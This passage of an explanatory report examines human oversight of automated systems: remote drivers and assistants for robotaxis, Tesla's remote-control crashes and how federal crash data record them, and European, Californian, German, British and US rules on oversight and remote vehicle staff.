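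The study's biggest gap is that it doesn't compare remote driving with ordinary driving. Safety drivers might also have intervened occasionally if the same people had driven the same streets from inside the car. Vay could measure the difference by having its drivers cover the same route both remotely and in the car, with the same safety drivers judging their mistakes.

*Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) followed 14 remote drivers over 24,222 km, including some trips with nobody in the car. The drivers' steering, braking and acceleration became smoother over roughly the first 600 km. Smoother driving often reflects better anticipation, but it can also mean that a driver failed to notice a hazard and so didn't brake hard for it.

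The same paper compares two ways of teaching drivers about an area. One group studied the area's roads in detail, while the other practised typical situations. The group that studied the roads braked less often and less sharply. But drivers with more than 500 km of practice drove 77% of that group's distance, compared with 9% of the other group's. Hans and colleagues accept that experience may explain part of the difference, but with such unequal groups it could explain all of it.

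None of these studies gives a crash record for Vay's cars without a safety driver. Even if the 24,222 km had been free of crashes, that would be weak evidence of safety. Human drivers in the insurers' study of Waymo had about four police-reportable crashes per million miles, or an average of 0.06 per 24,222 km. Vay would need to drive about 740,000 miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its crash rate was lower than theirs.

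### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Tesla's remote drivers have had several crashes. In Austin in July 2025, the software in one of its robotaxis failed to move the car forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote driver took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Electrek reports that the crash injured one person, who did not need a hospital stay. The car had no passengers, so the injured person was probably the monitor.

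In Austin in January 2026, a monitor in a stopped car asked for help with navigation. A remote driver took over, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, according to the federal crash record reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). The impact scraped the front left wing and tyre. Again, the car carried a monitor but no passengers.

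A third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, after a car stopped on a dead-end road and couldn't get out. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) quotes Tesla's account that the car went onto a grassy slope and then hit a "hidden tree stump" as the remote driver tried to recover it. The car was moving at 2 mph, and nobody was hurt.

Motorhead counted five crashes of Teslas driven by remote drivers by November 2026, three of them after Tesla began removing its safety monitors. Tesla was at fault in all five. In four, the remote driver took over after the car had stopped or couldn't continue. The report on the fifth doesn't explain why the remote driver took over.

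Latency probably played little part in Houston, because a car moving at 2 mph covers only about 27 centimetres in 300 milliseconds. A person in the driver's seat might also have missed a hidden stump, although someone standing beside the car might have found it. The collisions with the fence and the barricade are harder to excuse. Latency or a poor view may have contributed to them, but Tesla's accounts don't give the latency or describe what the remote driver could see.

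Tesla's monitors didn't prevent either of the first two crashes, whereas Vay's safety drivers corrected many mistakes by trainees. Vay's safety drivers had a steering wheel and pedals and knew what the trainee intended to do, so the difference doesn't show that Tesla's monitors were less attentive. A monitor who has just asked for expert help may also hesitate to overrule the expert.

### How the federal data record a remote driver

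The federal crash form has a field for the type of driver or operator. For the barricade crash, Tesla entered "None", although a remote employee was driving and a monitor was on board. According to Electrek, the Houston crash was the first that Tesla marked as involving a remote operator. Motorhead found that two of the five reports lack this mark and mention the remote driving only in their written accounts.

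Tesla also reported the automated driving system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes. This may result from the reporting rules rather than an attempt to mislead, because companies must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. But a researcher who relied on this entry would blame the software for a person's mistake, and searching the operator field for remote drivers would miss two of the five crashes.

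The public couldn't correct for this while Tesla's written accounts were confidential. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* that the data may be incomplete or unverified. A field showing who or what controlled the car just before impact, as Teoh and colleagues recommend, would solve much of the problem.

### Five crashes without a rate

Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff drive cars remotely, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. Five crashes in 500 remote takeovers would be a rate of one in 100, but five in 50,000 would be one in 10,000.

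Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, repeats Electrek's observation that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. This is inevitable, because companies don't file crash reports about takeovers that go well. For the same reason, we can't tell from the Houston crash how often remote drivers have to take over Tesla's cars, even though the company had only three active cars there.

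Remote drivers' share of crashes is a little more informative. Motorhead counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes up to September 2026, so remote drivers were at the controls in about 12% of them. If they drove 1% of the distance, they crashed about 13 times as often per mile as the cars did the rest of the time. Their true share of the distance may be even smaller, since they mostly move stuck cars.

That figure would be worrying, but it would be an unfair measure of the drivers' skill. They take over where the software has already failed, and a mile of dead ends and construction sites is harder to drive than a mile of ordinary street. It would be fairer to compare them with employees who travel to a stuck car and drive it away themselves.

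Motorhead also points out that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 involve a remote driver at the controls. That is because the two companies chose not to use remote driving, so the reports can't show whether Tesla's staff do it badly. Without remote driving, though, a car that can't follow advice must wait for someone to reach it.

Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter, quoted by Electrek, that specially trained staff in the United States can remotely move a stuck car forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, to get it out of a traffic lane. The company says it has never done this outside of training.

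### A planned service or a last resort

Vay chooses where its cars go, so it can test the mobile connection on each street beforehand and avoid tunnels where the signal is poor. Its remote drivers can learn the area, and they usually follow a trip from the beginning, so they don't have to work out an unfamiliar scene after a sudden call. The company can keep a safety driver in the car until a trainee is ready.

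A rescue driver has few of these advantages, since the car may stop anywhere, including places where the connection is weak. Rescue drivers also get little practice. If an average rescue covers 100 metres, a driver would need 4,000 rescues to cover the 400 km over which Vay's trainees improved most. Bainbridge's warning about operators who take over rarely, and only when something is wrong, closely fits rescue drivers. A company that uses remote driving as a last resort should give its staff regular practice on ordinary roads, with a safety driver on board.

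The argument for using remote drivers to rescue stalled cars is that the alternatives can be worse. During the San Francisco blackout, a remote driver might have moved some of the stalled Waymos in seconds, before anyone could reach them. The need is greater with Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, so a police officer can't simply get in and drive it.

Hans and Walter make a broader case for remote driving. In their example, a driverless truck reaches a long stretch of road works with missing lane markings. A remote assistant can help only after the truck has stopped, and the truck must then drive the rest by itself. A remote driver could drive it through the whole stretch. Where the connection is poor, they favour remote assistance, because a short interruption does less harm when the software is driving.

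Their reasoning is plausible, but they didn't test it, and Hans works for a company that provides remote driving. Construction sites are one of their main examples of where a remote driver would do better, yet one of Tesla's remote drivers hit a barricade at a construction site. The crash shows that remote drivers don't always handle road works well, though a single crash doesn't refute the argument.

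Low speed makes rescues safer, but it doesn't prevent mistakes. In Las Vegas, 61% of the trainees' failures to respond to another road user or obstacle happened below 6 mph, often at junctions. A collision at that speed is unlikely to hurt anyone inside the car, but it could injure a cyclist or a small child.

Automatic emergency braking can help too. Hans and Walter describe "shared control", in which the car checks the remote driver's commands and overrides them if they would cause a collision. At 9 mph, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 1.2 metres. A system that recognised the barricade from only two metres away would probably have had room to stop.

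Emergency braking is hardest to keep in some of the situations that call for a remote driver. If a car has stopped because its software mistakes a harmless plastic bag for a solid object, emergency braking may also prevent the remote driver from moving it. The company then has to let the driver override the brakes, which removes the protection against a real obstacle. As a compromise based on Waymo's rescue tool, a car whose brakes are overridden could be limited to 2 mph and a few metres at a time, with a fresh look at the surroundings before each move.

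## Laws that require human oversight, 1995 to 2026

Lawmakers treated a human decision-maker as a safeguard long before robotaxi services began. In 1995 the European Union's data-protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by computer alone. Article 15 covered decisions that significantly affected a person and rested on an automated evaluation of, for example, their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, provided the person's interests were protected.

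The drafters were worried about what psychologists now call automation bias. In 1992 the European Commission explained that a computer's result can look so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility. But the right applied only to fully automated decisions. An organisation could avoid it by having an employee approve the computer's result, and that employee might defer to the computer too readily.

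### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, keeps the same structure. Article 22 allows a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

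Regulators and courts have since made the rule harder to evade. Europe's data-protection authorities say in their guidance that token human review doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

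These rules don't require proof that the reviewer reduces errors. A bank could comply by employing a reviewer who reads every file and has full authority to overrule the software, even if the reviewer makes the bank's decisions worse.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about what the human must be able to do. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

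Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is unlikely to be enough, since Skitka's students missed just as many events after being trained about that kind of error. When a system identifies people remotely by their face or other features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. A second person may catch a careless mistake, but both can easily make the same error when two faces look alike.

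The Act was originally due to apply these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments moved that date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Companies have to document their oversight measures, but the Act sets no minimum correction rate and doesn't require them to compare results with and without the overseer. Gaube and colleagues warn that it is hard even to define tests of whether oversight complies with such rules. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to driverless cars, because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's separate approval rules. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those rules.

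### Green's argument against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight.

1. Governments use algorithms for serious decisions even though the algorithms make mistakes, can discriminate and handle unusual cases badly. Policymakers respond by requiring a person to oversee them.
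2. This protects the public only if overseers can recognise the algorithm's mistakes and improve on its decisions.
3. Research shows that people usually can't do this reliably. They accept bad advice, reject good advice and add biases of their own, and explanations of the algorithm's output don't dependably help.
4. The requirement therefore gives little protection, but it makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use.
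5. It also allows agencies and software suppliers to shift blame for failures to the overseer.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify the choice and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve the algorithm.

The claim about human ability is well supported, but it is too broad if it means that oversight always fails. Most of the bail judges in Angelova's study did worse than the algorithm, but Allegheny County's call screeners often investigated families whose risk scores were wrongly low. Green's proposal allows for both results, because an agency could present evidence like Allegheny's.

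There is less evidence that oversight rules help flawed algorithms gain acceptance. One example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score with a secret formula, partly because judges remained free to disagree with it. But it is hard to show that governments would use fewer bad algorithms without such rules. Australia's government, for example, removed human checks from Robodebt and still used it.

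### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this shifting of blame after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

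The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this description. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged the safety driver the following year, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family. The distracted driver deserved some of the blame, but Uber had disabled the Volvo's emergency braking and reduced the crew to one person. The criminal case held no one responsible for those decisions.

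Remote assistants could easily end up in the same position. The assistant in Austin gave a wrong answer about a school bus, but Waymo chose the question, supplied the images and let the car pass the bus on the basis of a single "No". If investigators stopped at the assistant's mistake, the company would have less reason to change any of those things.

### Accountability, appeals and better design

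Defenders of oversight can reply that a human does more than correct errors. Someone wrongly accused of fraud needs a person who can hear their side, reopen the case and answer for the result. That person can help even if they judge no better than the software, because the accused may supply facts the software lacked. Many people in Michigan could have explained their wages if the questionnaire had reached them.

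This is a strong argument for appeals, and Green's evidence about routine review does little to weaken it. It is a weaker argument for having an official approve every decision, because that official may see only what the software saw. An official also can't fairly be held accountable without real power over the outcome. For cars, an appeal can lead to compensation after a crash or change a bad practice, but there is no time to appeal before the crash happens.

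Another reply is that oversight often fails because organisations design it badly. A framework by Gaube and colleagues, from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, sets out five conditions for successful oversight. Overseers must have the relevant information in time, notice signs of trouble, interpret them correctly, and have the authority, skill and willingness to act. An effective action must also be practical in the circumstances.

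These conditions help diagnose a failure. In Austin, the assistant could have kept the car waiting with one word, so the failure probably happened because the images were poor or because the assistant overlooked or misunderstood the signals. Better cameras would fix only the poor images.

The framework also distinguishes people who oversee single decisions from those who study results across many cases and redesign the system, and from those who enforce legal and contractual duties. An analyst with a fleet's records could notice that a software update had made the cars worse at recognising buses, and should have the authority to suspend the update.

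Gaube and colleagues tried their planning template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The exercise suggests that organisations can find weaknesses in their oversight, but it didn't measure whether the template reduced harm. The Nairobi clinics provide some evidence that fixing such weaknesses works, because coaching and feedback there led clinicians to resolve more of the software's warnings.

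Gaube and colleagues cite both Green and Elish, and agree that merely having an overseer can create an illusion of control. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do until there is evidence. Green would make the agency wait, which seems right for a new welfare algorithm when the existing process works tolerably. Waiting is less clearly right for remote assistance, because removing the assistants from an existing robotaxi service could leave more cars stuck in traffic.

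### Rules for remote vehicle staff

Rules for remote staff can regulate their qualifications, their workload, the signal delay or the results they achieve. Most existing rules concentrate on qualifications.

| | Qualifications | Workload | Latency | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (in force) | Licence and training; permits for remote drivers only | Company explains its staffing; limits on hours only for remote drivers of heavy trucks | Company discloses it; no ceiling | Response time to emergency services; reports of crashes and stranded cars |
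| Germany (in force) | Licence and training for remote drivers; technical qualification for supervisors of driverless cars | No fixed number of cars per supervisor | Connection is part of the approval for remote driving | Review of the remote-driving trial |
| Britain (being phased in) | Left mainly to the licensing of operators | Left mainly to the licensing of operators | No general ceiling in the 2024 Act | Safety standard for the vehicles |
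| US Congress (proposed) | Promised in a bill from Senator Markey | None in the proposals below | Promised in the same bill | Mileage, unplanned stops and injuries |
| Washington, DC (proposed) | Driving licence | Limits on hours and on cars per operator | None announced | None announced for remote staff |

### Who may do the job in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026. The state's earlier rule, reproduced in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, required companies to train their remote operators and certify that those operators had the right class of licence. The new rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department adopted SAE International's definitions after the industry objected to the department's own.

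The test-vehicle rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* are much stricter about remote drivers. They need a permit and must have held a licence for at least three years. They can't have more than one point for traffic violations, have been at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone, or have a drink- or drug-driving conviction from the previous ten years. Remote assistants need only a valid licence. The state dropped a planned permit requirement for them from the final version, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

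Treating the jobs differently makes sense, since a remote driver's mistake directly affects how the car moves. But a clean driving record is weak evidence of skill at either job. Vay's trainees were all experienced, licensed drivers, and they still made many mistakes at first. California also requires companies to train, assess and certify staff for each type of task or request they handle, which is more promising. The regulation doesn't set a pass mark or a minimum amount of practice, so the value of this requirement will depend on the companies' tests.

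California's DMV accepts foreign licences, which allows companies to employ remote staff abroad, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing.

### Workload and delay

California doesn't set the number of cars per assistant. A company must describe how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants must be available. This is sensible in principle, but the regulation doesn't require the description to cover a citywide blackout as well as an ordinary day.

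Companies must assess the risk of fatigue among remote drivers, but the corresponding section on assistants doesn't require this. Remote drivers of heavy trucks must follow truckers' limits on working hours, while remote drivers of ordinary cars have no limit. The California State Assembly paper points out that taxi drivers in the state may not drive for more than 12 hours in any 24 without a six-hour break. There is no obvious reason why remote drivers should need less protection from fatigue than drivers inside the car.

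The rules on delay also seem to focus on remote assistants, although latency matters more for remote drivers. Before driverless testing or commercial service, a company must submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles are acceptably safe. It must give the average and maximum latency between the car and the remote assistant, and describe tests showing that the service can cope with it. Read literally, the requirement leaves out remote drivers, for whom a latency limit tied to the car's speed would be useful.

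Since July 2026, the state has required staff who know the car's situation to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and companies to direct their cars away from an emergency area within two minutes of an official request. The 30-second limit addresses the delays on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco blackout, but a fast answer helps only if the person on the phone can also get the car moved.

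### What California's data will show

In its announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV promises broader data on mileage, system failures, hard braking and "vehicle immobilizations". An immobilisation report must state where the car stopped, for how long, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether remote assistance was tried before someone moved the car by other means.

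These reports will show some of the assistants' failures but few of their successes. Under the regulation, a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Most of Waymo's stoppages during the blackout might therefore not count, even if a car blocked a lane for several minutes while it waited for an answer. The form has an option for cars moved by an assistant's command, so companies may report some of these stops as well. The DMV should clarify which stops companies must report before anyone compares them.

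California has also stopped collecting reports of every "disengagement", in which a test driver or the company switched off the automated driving for safety reasons. Companies now report only takeovers that respond to a malfunction. The DMV argues that the old counts included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety. They were a poor way to rank companies, because a cautious test driver made the software look worse. But the new reports could miss cases where a safety driver prevents a crash because the software, though working as designed, has misjudged a pedestrian.

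Police can now issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice would create an official record of a car passing a school bus, but it has no set penalty and doesn't record whether an assistant told the car to go. The DMV can ask the company for more information.

The public may not see all of this, because companies can mark parts of their filings as confidential if they justify it. The redacted version may then be open to public-records requests. The state's Public Utilities Commission has separate requirements for robotaxi services, which the new rules leave unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). That matters because Waymo's filing with the commission made the number of blackout stoppages public.

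### Germany and Britain

Germany regulates remote assistance and remote driving under separate rules. A 2021 law allows driverless cars in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" is available to deactivate the car or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. A 2022 ordinance requires the supervisor to have an engineering degree or a similar technical qualification. That may help a supervisor understand a fault in the car, but there is no evidence that engineers are better at judging whether a bus has its lights flashing. Testing candidates on the actual task, as White and colleagues recommend for passport staff, seems a better way to choose supervisors.

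The law also requires the car's keeper to store data, including the connection's latency, and to give them to the federal vehicle authority on request. The authority can share data with researchers if the data don't identify anyone. This is less open than publishing the data, but it could allow independent studies of problems that companies prefer not to discuss.

Germany's ordinance on remote driving took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial. It requires approval of the vehicle's equipment and operating area, and suitable training for the driver. The area approval suits a planned service like Vay's well. The planned review will be much more useful if companies provide data comparing remote driving with ordinary driving, which Vay's studies do not.

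Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts most of the responsibility on companies. The government must set safety principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A licensed operator must detect and deal with problems on journeys where nobody in the car is responsible for driving. The government must also monitor and report on how the vehicles perform. Of the existing laws, this one comes closest to regulating results, but it concerns the safety of the whole service, so a company with excellent software could meet the standard even if its human assistants contributed nothing.

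British law also does more to avoid misplaced blame. The Act protects a person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and it creates investigators to learn from incidents rather than assign fault. In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, recommended that remote drivers should not be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection. It also recommended banning remote driving from abroad, where British authorities would struggle to enforce the law.

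### Proposals in the United States

Several American proposals concern where remote staff work. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) reports that the BUILD America 250 Act would require remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers for driverless trucks to be in the United States or its territories. This would make it easier to inspect control centres and enforce American law, but it wouldn't show that the staff are good at the job. The rule also wouldn't cover Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, because they help robotaxis rather than trucks.

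On 31 March 2026 Senator Markey called on federal safety officials to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). His office also promised a bill setting standards for remote assistants' location and qualifications, and for latency and reporting. Such a bill would cover more of the assistants' work than the truck proposal, but its value would depend especially on whether companies had to report how often assistants change a car's plan and how often they are wrong.

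Markey had already introduced the AV Safety Data Act on 29 January. It would make NHTSA require reports of mileage, unplanned stoppages and injuries, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). Outsiders need the mileage to turn crash counts into rates. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would create a repository of safety data for comparing driverless trucks with human-driven fleets, according to Gallagher's *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*. The data from both bills would help show whether the vehicles are safe but would not separate the remote staff's contribution from the software's.

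The most direct attempt to control workload is a Washington, DC bill, revised in November 2026, that would let the city limit remote operators' hours and set the number of vehicles each may handle (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). Research on fatigue and attention gives good support for limiting hours. A fixed ratio of vehicles to operators is cruder, because staffing that suits a normal afternoon may be far too low during a blackout. Limiting how long a stopped car may wait for an answer, and testing that limit in regular drills, would address that problem directly and let the company decide whether to hire more people or improve the software.
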